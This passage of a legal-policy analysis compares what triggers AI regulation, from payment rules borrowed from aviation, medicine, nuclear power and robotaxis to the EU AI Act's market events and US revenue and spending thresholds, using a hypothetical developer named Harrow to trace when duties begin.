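Nuclear regulators have also let large businesses use a research category. Until 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed big power stations under a part of section 104 for demonstrating the practical value of nuclear energy. Duke Power got permits this way for its Oconee plant in South Carolina, although it built the plant to sell electricity. Several cities that distributed electricity objected because only a section 103 licence required a review of the plant's effects on competition. They lost in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission*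 in 1969. Congress moved new commercial power stations into section 103 the following year.

### Robotaxi fares in California

California divides oversight of robotaxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public outside a test. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Under rules the CPUC set in 2018 and 2020, companies in its pilot programmes could offer free rides but needed deployment permits from both agencies to charge for driverless rides.

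These permits are for cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision, so Tesla could charge for a beta version of its driver-assistance software without one.

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, it voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge throughout the city at any hour. City officials had opposed the expansion because robotaxis kept getting in the way of buses and fire engines. A vote about fares was a poor way to settle that complaint, because an empty test car can also block a fire engine and refusing fares would not by itself have taken the cars off the road.

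On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, in particular by not initially showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed the claim about the footage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

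The suspension applied to free and paid driverless rides alike, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV evidently cared most about whether a human could take over. The victim was not a customer, so duties owed to paying passengers would not have covered her.

Waymo kept its permits and continued to charge for rides in San Francisco. Its trips add the same evidence about how safely its cars drive whether or not passengers pay.

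### When research gets more scrutiny than business

Sometimes research faces heavier oversight than ordinary practice. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved, and the rules on investigational drugs do not apply. If they enrol patients in a study to win approval for that purpose, the study needs an application to the FDA. Some studies that are exempt from the application still need an ethics board's review and the patients' informed consent. Iowa State University tells its researchers to expect special labelling, monitoring and record-keeping as well.

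A patient may swallow the same pill in ordinary treatment and in a research study. The usual justification for regulating the study differently is that a doctor treating a patient is trying to help that patient, whereas a researcher is also trying to learn something that will help others. Participants in the study bear risks for strangers, so someone independent should check that the risks are reasonable and that the participants understand them.

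Outside medicine, a private company can face less oversight than a university researcher doing the same work. In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts affected what they wrote. The results appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2014 and caused an outcry because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. The journal's editors expressed concern but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. A university psychologist who ran the same experiment with a federal grant would normally have needed an ethics board's approval.

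Harrow could likewise test two versions of its chatbot on a million subscribers to see which kept them talking longer, and call the test product development. If the public bears the risks of an experiment, the label "research" is a reason to give people more protection. A company that calls its release a research preview has arguably admitted that it does not yet know the risks.

### Would payment work as well for AI?

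The payment rules in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and robotaxis add to duties that already apply. Pillard points out that every American flight must follow basic rules, such as those on seat belts, altitude and right of way. Drug trials need permission before the first dose, a research reactor needs a licence, and even a free robotaxi needs a permit. Someone who gets around the payment rule must still meet these basic duties. A payment trigger for AI would be much safer if it added to a similar set of basic duties than if it replaced them.

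Payment is also a better sign of who needs government protection in aviation than for chatbots. People who fly for free are often friends or relatives of the pilot, while paying passengers are often strangers who need the government to check the pilot's skill. Almost all chatbot users are strangers to the developer. Free users know no more about how the model works than subscribers do, and there are usually more of them.

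Regulators could also tie payment to something fairly distinct, such as a flight, a course of treatment or a ride. That was harder with the reactor because one machine served several purposes, as a foundation model does. Harrow's free users, paying users and engineers all use the same weights, so a fault that endangers one group probably endangers the others. It would make little sense to protect the weights from theft only for the sake of paying users.

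The most promising idea to borrow is the FAA's combination of a broad definition of compensation and an offer to the public. Such a rule would probably cover Harrow's free preview in month 10, four months before the first subscription, but not the small group of invited testers in month 8. It would provide less certainty, since officials would have to judge what Harrow hoped to gain and how open its offer was. It still would not cover Harrow's internal use in month 5.

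## Laws triggered by supply to the market, paid or free

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, generally applies once a developer supplies an AI system or model as part of a business, whether paid or free. Product liability law in Europe and the United States also covers products that companies give away, and China regulates chatbots once they serve the public. Payment seldom triggers the main duties under these laws, but it can end an exemption or determine who may sue.

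### How duties begin under the AI Act

The Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model* is roughly a foundation model. An *AI system* is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it may contain a general-purpose model. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing count as *high-risk* and are subject to much heavier duties than most other systems.

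Article 3 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, defines three events that can start the duties:

1. *Making available on the market* means supplying a system or general-purpose model to others in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
2. *Placing on the market* means making it available in the EU for the first time.
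3. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose.

Putting a system into service requires no commercial activity. A company that builds a program to rank applicants for its own vacancies has put a high-risk system into service, even if it never sells or supplies the program to anyone else. The definition of "putting into service" does not mention models, so a general-purpose model normally has to reach the market before its developer has any legal obligations.

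Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, list ways a developer can place a general-purpose model on the market. It can offer the model through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use it. It can also upload the weights to a public repository, copy the model onto a customer's servers, or build it into a chatbot or phone app. Some internal uses also count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

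Harrow would therefore place its model on the EU market in month 10, when Europeans can open free accounts, and the subscription in month 14 changes nothing. The partners' access in month 8 is harder to classify. EU product law does not count handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market, but the Commission does count the first supply of a model to a company that builds on it. Harrow can argue that the model is still unfinished if its partners only look for faults, but that argument fails once they start using it in their own products.

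The Commission has also decided who owes the duties when several companies handle one model. A startup that trains somebody else's model further becomes the provider of the result only if it changes the model significantly, which roughly means using more than a third of the original training computation. Harrow used 2 × 10^26 operations, so a legal-software startup would owe the duties for models only if it used more than about 6.7 × 10^25 of its own. Below that amount, it would still owe any duties that apply to the system it sells. If Harrow clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, a customer that brought the model there inside a product would become its provider instead.

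### When free supply is commercial

The AI Act does not define "commercial activity", so lawyers turn to the 2022 *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's manual on EU product law. The *Blue Guide* describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". Whether that context exists depends on the individual case, including how regularly the supplier provides goods, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supply by charities and hobbyists normally does not count.

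Price is not one of the factors, and a gift counts as a supply, as does a sale, loan or lease. The *Blue Guide* links this to traceability, since every business in the supply chain has to help keep non-compliant products out of circulation. A phone charger given away with a magazine can start a fire as easily as one bought in a shop. If the rules covered only paid products, the publisher could avoid them by charging only for the magazine, and an AI developer could avoid them by giving away a model and selling the cloud computing needed to run it.

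For a large company, this test is easier to apply than the American aviation rule, which requires officials to work out what a pilot hoped to gain from a flight. Nobody has to prove why an advertising company gave away its chatbot, because such a company regularly supplies software. The result is much less certain for everyone else. A student who uploads one small model looks like a hobbyist, but a university laboratory that publishes a new model every few months with money from an industrial sponsor might be commercial, and its lawyers cannot look up whether it is.

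### Research, development and open source

The Act has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any kind, including by companies, until the system or model is on the market or in service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

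Harrow can therefore train its model and test it in the laboratory before most of its duties begin, but it must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run will pass 10^25 operations.

Open-source developers get partial relief. The Act exempts openly licensed systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its prohibitions or need a transparency notice. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which duties remain:

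| Duty of a model's provider | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

For a model to qualify, the provider must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The licence must let anyone use, change and distribute the model "without monetisation". Models with *systemic risk* never qualify. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, so Harrow would have to meet every duty in the table even if it published its weights.

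Under Recital 103, in the Act's non-binding preamble, monetisation includes charging for the model, charging for technical support, and earning money through a software platform tied to the model. It also includes using personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading a model to an open repository is not monetisation in itself. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a developer that lets academics use a model for free but charges companies for a licence has monetised it. Selling optional support or extra tools does not count as monetisation, as long as everyone can use the model freely without them.

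This is the closest thing in the AI Act to a commercial trigger. If a small American developer has published a model openly and then starts selling licences to commercial users, it now has to write two sets of documentation and appoint a European representative.

The reasons for the relief explain only part of this. The Commission's guidelines give two: open models contribute to research and innovation, and publishing the weights makes the models transparent. Charging companies may reduce the contribution to innovation, but it doesn't make weights that anyone can inspect less transparent. The extra duties are administrative. Whether the Act requires a developer to test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft depends on the model's capabilities or impact, not on income.

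### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left the three market events and the exemptions for research and open source unchanged. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It also let more companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market.

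The Omnibus did give providers more to gain from an early market launch. Under the *Blue Guide*, each unit of a product reaches the market separately. A washing machine must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer first supplies that particular machine, even if the design is ten years old. But the Omnibus lets a provider that lawfully supplies one unit of a high-risk AI system before the deadline go on supplying identical units afterwards, without new duties, until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company could sell its hiring software to one private employer in November 2027 and the same software to hundreds more in 2029. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline, although market triggers usually encourage delay.

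The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if its purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble says that providers may still develop the underlying technical abilities, so even for some of the worst uses of AI, the provider's duty begins with supply.

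### Publishing a research model

Machine-learning researchers commonly publish their code and models with their papers so that others can check and extend the work. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that publishing these can bring a researcher under the EU AI Act.

Their argument relies on a gap in the wording. Article 2(6) exempts systems that researchers develop and put into service for science, but it does not mention placing them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts work only until the system reaches the market. Because supply can be free, uploading a model to a public repository may count as placing it on the market, and a researcher who does so may lose both exemptions at once. A company's research team could also make a whole project subject to the rules years before it has a product.

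Grading school essays is a high-risk use. If the Act applies to a doctoral student who publishes a program that does this, the student needs a risk-management system that runs for the program's whole life, records of how the data were chosen, and plans for backup and failure. Wernick and Meding note that fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, although the penalties are aimed primarily at companies.

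Wernick and Meding consider four objections, one of which is that EU law protects the freedom of science, so the Act should not be read against researchers because it does not mention publication. They reply that legislators already tried to protect that freedom by writing exemptions, which do not cover a central part of how the field works.

Wernick and Meding answer the objection that academic publication is not a commercial activity by arguing that "commercial" should have a broad meaning here, close to "professional". The Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and it expressly lists public authorities among possible providers. Many high-risk systems belong to government, so excluding every non-commercial body would defeat the Act's purpose. The Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for people who use AI systems, not for those who provide them.

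This reply is weaker than the rest of their case. A public agency that builds its own system to detect benefit fraud puts that system into service, which the Act covers even without commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover governments without reading "commercial" broadly enough to include a university's free upload. The *Blue Guide* also suggests that a researcher who publishes one model with one paper is not acting commercially, though it suggests this much less clearly for a laboratory with regular releases and corporate partners.

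Some might also object that product law applies to finished products, whereas research is unfinished by nature. Wernick and Meding answer that nobody can say when an AI system is finished, because the Act itself allows for some systems to keep adapting after deployment. The remaining objection is that dangerous research should be regulated. Wernick and Meding agree that researchers should not publish everything, but point out that rules written for manufacturers are a poor way to identify dangerous work.

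Until the law is clearer, they suggest three ways to reduce the risk. Researchers could publish only a model's weights, without an interface, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. They could also label a release as intended for scientific research, or restrict other uses in the licence. Publishing only the weights does not help with general-purpose models, because separate duties apply to them, and limiting a model to research disqualifies it from the open-source relief. A researcher who tries to stay out of the market may therefore have to produce more documentation than one who lets businesses use the model.

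Wernick and Meding would prefer the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation that says when academic publication triggers it. They would also give researchers who have to comply the concessions that small companies get. The Omnibus extended several of those concessions to mid-sized companies. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions.

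Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. They expect harm from cautious legal departments that tell researchers not to publish. They put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%, by analogy with the EU's data protection law, whose difficulties for medical research took years to become clear. That is a guess about influence, not an estimate of how often a court would find a researcher liable.

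### European liability and cybersecurity law

The AI Act sets developers' duties before and after supply, while separate EU rules determine who pays when a defective product hurts somebody. Since 1985, producers have had to pay for such harm even if they were not careless. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, though courts can presume some of this when the technology is too complex to explain. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

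The directive also covers free products, but it exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's code into a product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If Harrow uses conversations from its free preview to train its next model, it will struggle to argue that the preview was not commercial.

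The directive also addresses a weakness of triggers that apply only once. Under the 1985 rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went into circulation. That made sense for products like ladders, which the producer does not change after sale, but an update can make a chatbot defective two years after launch. The new directive therefore removes this defence for defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control.

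The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, has the most detailed account of what makes free software commercial. Most of its duties start in December 2027. Its preamble names several signs of commercial activity apart from charging for the software:

- charging for technical support beyond what the support costs;
- intending to earn money in another way, for example through a platform that sells other services;
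- requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability;
- accepting donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the product.

A volunteer project that costs €80,000 a year to run does not become commercial by accepting €75,000 in donations. Accepting €120,000 might make it commercial, but not if the project has no intention of making a profit. Regular releases and code contributed by companies do not by themselves make a project commercial. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties than full compliance would require.

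These tests are more predictable than the *Blue Guide*'s because an accountant can check most of them. They also suit a law meant to spare volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes services that people reach only through a web browser, so it would apply more clearly to Harrow's phone app than to its website.

### China's test of service to the public

China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft also covered research and development. The final version explicitly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

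Providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithm if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, whether or not users pay for it. A free chatbot is at least as likely to have that ability as an expensive one. Providers must also keep illegal content out of the output, label synthetic images and video, and handle complaints.

The Chinese and European tests would both cover Harrow's free preview in month 10, but they differ on a model that a laboratory builds for one bank under a $600 million contract. Delivering that model is a supply in the course of a commercial activity in the EU, while China's Interim Measures do not cover it if only the bank's staff use it. China's test suits a government that worries mainly about what the public sees and reads. It would be a poor way to judge the danger of a model that helps a few skilled people attack computer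 networks.

### Free users and American law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's market trigger, but several older bodies of law apply once a company supplies a product. One is product liability, which is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, applies it to anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products. That includes companies that give products away to promote them or some other business, but not a person who sells an old lawnmower to a neighbour. A trigger based on charging would instead cover the lawnmower sale and exempt the giveaways.

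Harrow's free preview promotes its later subscription, so Harrow would probably count as a distributor. It is less clear whether a chatbot is a product, because the *Restatement*'s basic definition covers tangible things.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the company that made it, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

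The case is only indirect evidence about free users, because Garcia said in her complaint that her son had paid for a monthly subscription. But the court's reasoning about design did not depend on the payment, and a missing age check is the same defect on a free account. The court also decided only that the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

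The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not consumers pay. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the agency's charges that it had misled people about their control over their personal information, although its social network was free. The FTC's powers mostly cover organisations that operate for the profit of their owners or members, so a genuine charity that releases a chatbot may be beyond its reach even if it charges a fee.

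State attorneys general have similar powers over deception. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. If a false assurance of safety led a parent to let a child use ChatGPT, it would matter little whether the account was free. The allegations are unproven, but the suits show that states are willing to enforce duties of honesty and care on behalf of people who may have paid nothing.

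Payment matters more when consumers sue for themselves. The implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use generally comes with a sale. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private person can sue only after losing money or property because of the unfair practice, while the state's attorney general does not have to show a loss. A subscriber who paid $20 a month because of a false safety claim could meet that condition, but a free user who believed the same claim might have to rely on the attorney general.

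## Revenue thresholds in frontier AI law

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from advertising, groceries or anything else unrelated to AI, and the duties don't depend on whether a particular user paid. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would instead use a test that combines revenue with spending on AI.

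### California's two classes of developer

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company can exceed the threshold while losing billions of dollars.

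| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model on release, such as its intended uses and supported languages | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
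| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |

A *catastrophic risk* is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The safety framework explains how the developer tests for such risks, what it does about them and how it protects the model's weights. A smaller developer therefore has to publish which languages its model supports, but not whether anyone checked if the model could help build a biological weapon. SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

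The test is based on revenue from a completed year, so it applies later than the headline figure suggests. Suppose Harrow's month 1 is a January, and its monthly revenue rises by the same amount every month after the subscription opens in month 14. By month 29 it earns about $42 million a month, a yearly rate of $500 million, but it is not yet a large developer because it earned only about $153 million in its second calendar year. It earns about $550 million in its third, so it becomes a large developer in month 37, more than two years after the free preview opened.

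When legislators first added a revenue test to the bill in 2025, they set the threshold at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million before passing the law that September. They presented the exemption for smaller companies as provisional. As Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in *More on SB 53*, the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So legislators thought the danger came mainly from big companies for now. That was a reasonable guess about who could afford to build the most capable models, but it overlooks companies that build with investors' money.

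### New York and Illinois

New York switched from a spending test to a revenue test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. As a result, the act no longer covers developers that spend heavily before they earn anything.

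Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold but also requires third-party audits. It is the only one of the three state laws to do so, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign SB 315 soon, and by July the sponsors of the federal bill were listing it among the state statutes they wanted to displace.

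With a shared revenue threshold, a developer has to track only one figure, but a company below it is exempt from the heavier duties in all three states.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their bill on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same starting point as SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it sorts developers into three tiers:

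- *Every frontier developer* must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of the weights and loss of control over a model.
- *Large frontier developers* have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Department of Commerce and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use.
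- *Very large frontier developers* have had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. They must also hire a verification organisation that the government has licensed, which reports on them at least every six months.

An auditor of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. A licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier finds a shortcoming, the developer has fourteen days to explain how it will address it, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that plan is adequate.

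Registration is a light requirement. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model, but the statement mostly names the company, its offices and its main owners. The model does not need the Department of Commerce's approval.

The bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's $500 million. The bill also applies the test on the first day of every month instead of once a year. On the same assumptions, Harrow's total revenue passes $50 million in month 20. If Harrow has also spent $1 billion by then, it becomes a large developer in month 21, sixteen months earlier than under SB 53. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework.

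The federal bill also adds a spending condition, which reverses how some companies rank compared with California's law. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual revenue that trains one frontier model for $300 million and spends nothing else on AI is a large developer in California but would be in the lowest federal tier. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI would be large under the federal bill but not in California. The federal test is better in both cases because the laboratory is more likely to build something dangerous.

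Those differences would matter because the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The federal tiers would then replace the $500 million revenue threshold.

A free release can count as deployment. The bill defines *deploying* a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Harrow's release to invited testers in month 8 would probably fall under that exception. Its free preview in month 10 would not, so Harrow would have to publish a report then, four months before its first sale.

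The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, regardless of the developer's revenue, on finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. This power partly covers small developers, but the government has to know about the danger first. Large developers regularly submit summaries of their risks, while those in the lowest tier mostly report after something has gone wrong.

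The FRONTIER Act would require an under secretary to review its thresholds every two years and set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training methods became so cheap that a company could build a dangerous model for $400 million, covering that company would require a lower spending threshold, which only Congress could enact.

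### From the June draft to a stalled bill

The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. DLA Piper found that the draft's provisions on frontier models borrowed heavily from the state laws. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier, whereas the July bill would require this only of very large ones. The draft's rules on transparency and verification would have expired after three years.

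Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said that tying coverage to large investments in research and development would confine the bill to a handful of companies and leave startups free to build (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He did not explain why a company that had made such investments should also need revenue to be covered.

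The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. In late August one of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. If the current Congress does not pass the bill by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

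### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued for a revenue threshold in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, before California settled on $500 million. They wanted a threshold that would exempt startups, which they call "Little Tech", while still covering the big platforms. They considered basing it on the cost of training a model, the computing power used to train it, or the developer's revenue.

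They argue that a cost threshold works well for buildings because an expensive building almost always has a large, easily identified developer. It is harder to apply to AI models because several companies may contribute to one model. If one developer spends $40 million on the first stage of training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it is unclear whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million.

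To illustrate the problem, they use a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama further on worked examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research that produced the examples very likely cost millions, and Meta and DeepSeek's total research costs associated with the model were closer to $1 billion. In a law, "the cost of the model" could refer to any of these figures. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts.

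Critics of thresholds based on computing power object mainly that computers improve so fast that a threshold soon covers ordinary models. A revenue threshold avoids this problem. It also works when many others have contributed to a company's model, because the company still knows its own revenue. The company can use that revenue to pay the lawyers and accountants it needs to comply. A revenue threshold also exempts startups that are still building their products.

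This argument is strongest on measurement. Its claim about resources is weaker, as Appenzeller and Perault partly concede. They write that because training is so expensive, even substantial revenue can give a misleading picture of what a company could spend on compliance without falling behind its competitors. That is a problem for their own proposal, because it makes revenue a poor guide to what they want it to measure.

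It also leads them to suggest very high thresholds. They dismiss a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold as far too low, and view more favourably a Texas proposal set at $100 billion and an antitrust bill in Congress set at $550 billion. In 2025, a threshold of $100 billion in annual revenue would have covered Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Exempting two leading developers would have made a law on the most capable models nearly useless for safety, however well it protected competition.

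### Chilson's objection

Chilson objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trains it, so the developer's revenue is irrelevant if legislators are worried about what the model can do. He argues that exempting small developers contradicts the legislature's own reasons for passing the law, and he attributes the exemption to coalition-building by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. But he does not want California to cover small developers, because he thinks that the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of any size.

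He acknowledges the practical defence that compliance is expensive and that exempting smaller firms may keep the law from protecting established companies against new rivals. This defence would be strong if SB 53 covered seven-person companies with ordinary software. It is weaker for companies that can already pay for enormous training runs, except where a duty is very costly, as with the federal bill's continuous verification.

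*More on SB 53* also raises less obvious problems with a company-wide revenue threshold. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. SB 53 gives each of them a small reason to license a frontier model instead of building one, though Chilson expects most to do that anyway because building is so expensive. A large company might also pay a small, exempt developer to do the regulated work. Any sharp threshold also gives growing firms a reason to keep their revenue just below it.

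Chilson assumes that a bank that customises somebody else's model has no obligations under SB 53. A reader of his post questioned this. The law counts the computing power used "for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning" that a developer applies to an earlier model. If that includes another company's original run, a bank with $2 billion in revenue could become a large frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to adapt an open-weight model. That result would be absurd, and a court might well avoid it by counting only the computing power the bank itself used.

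The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same wording to count computing power, but the ambiguity would do less harm there because the bank would have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years before it was required to have a safety framework. In this respect, adding a spending condition protects ordinary companies better than a revenue threshold does.

### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead of revenue as the threshold. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above, so a hospital chain that spent $1 billion on software for reading X-rays would not be covered. The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts money spent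 on developing any kind of AI, but only frontier developers have to apply it.

Because planned spending counts, duties can begin before the money is spent. A company that raises $3 billion in January and budgets $2 billion of it for research would be covered at once. But plans are harder to check than accounts, and a company could keep its official budget at $990 million and then overspend. It would still be covered the following January, when the regulator could check its actual spending.

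Ball and Ramakrishnan defend this trigger by comparing AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because a failure in one part can make its products elsewhere risky overnight, whereas it makes sense to regulate drugs individually because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a careless hiring process or a stolen training method can endanger everything the company makes. They also expect the list of leading developers, and what those developers spend, to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the figure less often.

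The trigger avoids Appenzeller and Perault's question about who paid for a model, because a company that spends $10 million refining another developer's model counts only that $10 million. But it still covers startups that raise and spend huge sums, which Appenzeller and Perault want to spare. Ball and Ramakrishnan would not want to exempt them, because they consider a company with a billion-dollar research budget a major developer even if it has never had a customer.

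One objection to their proposal is that a developer could divide its research among several companies, each spending $900 million. They answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tricks. Banking regulators look at who controls a company, labour law can treat several firms as a single employer, and courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company that exists only on paper. They add that such an attempt would be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 address the problem more directly by adding affiliates' figures together.

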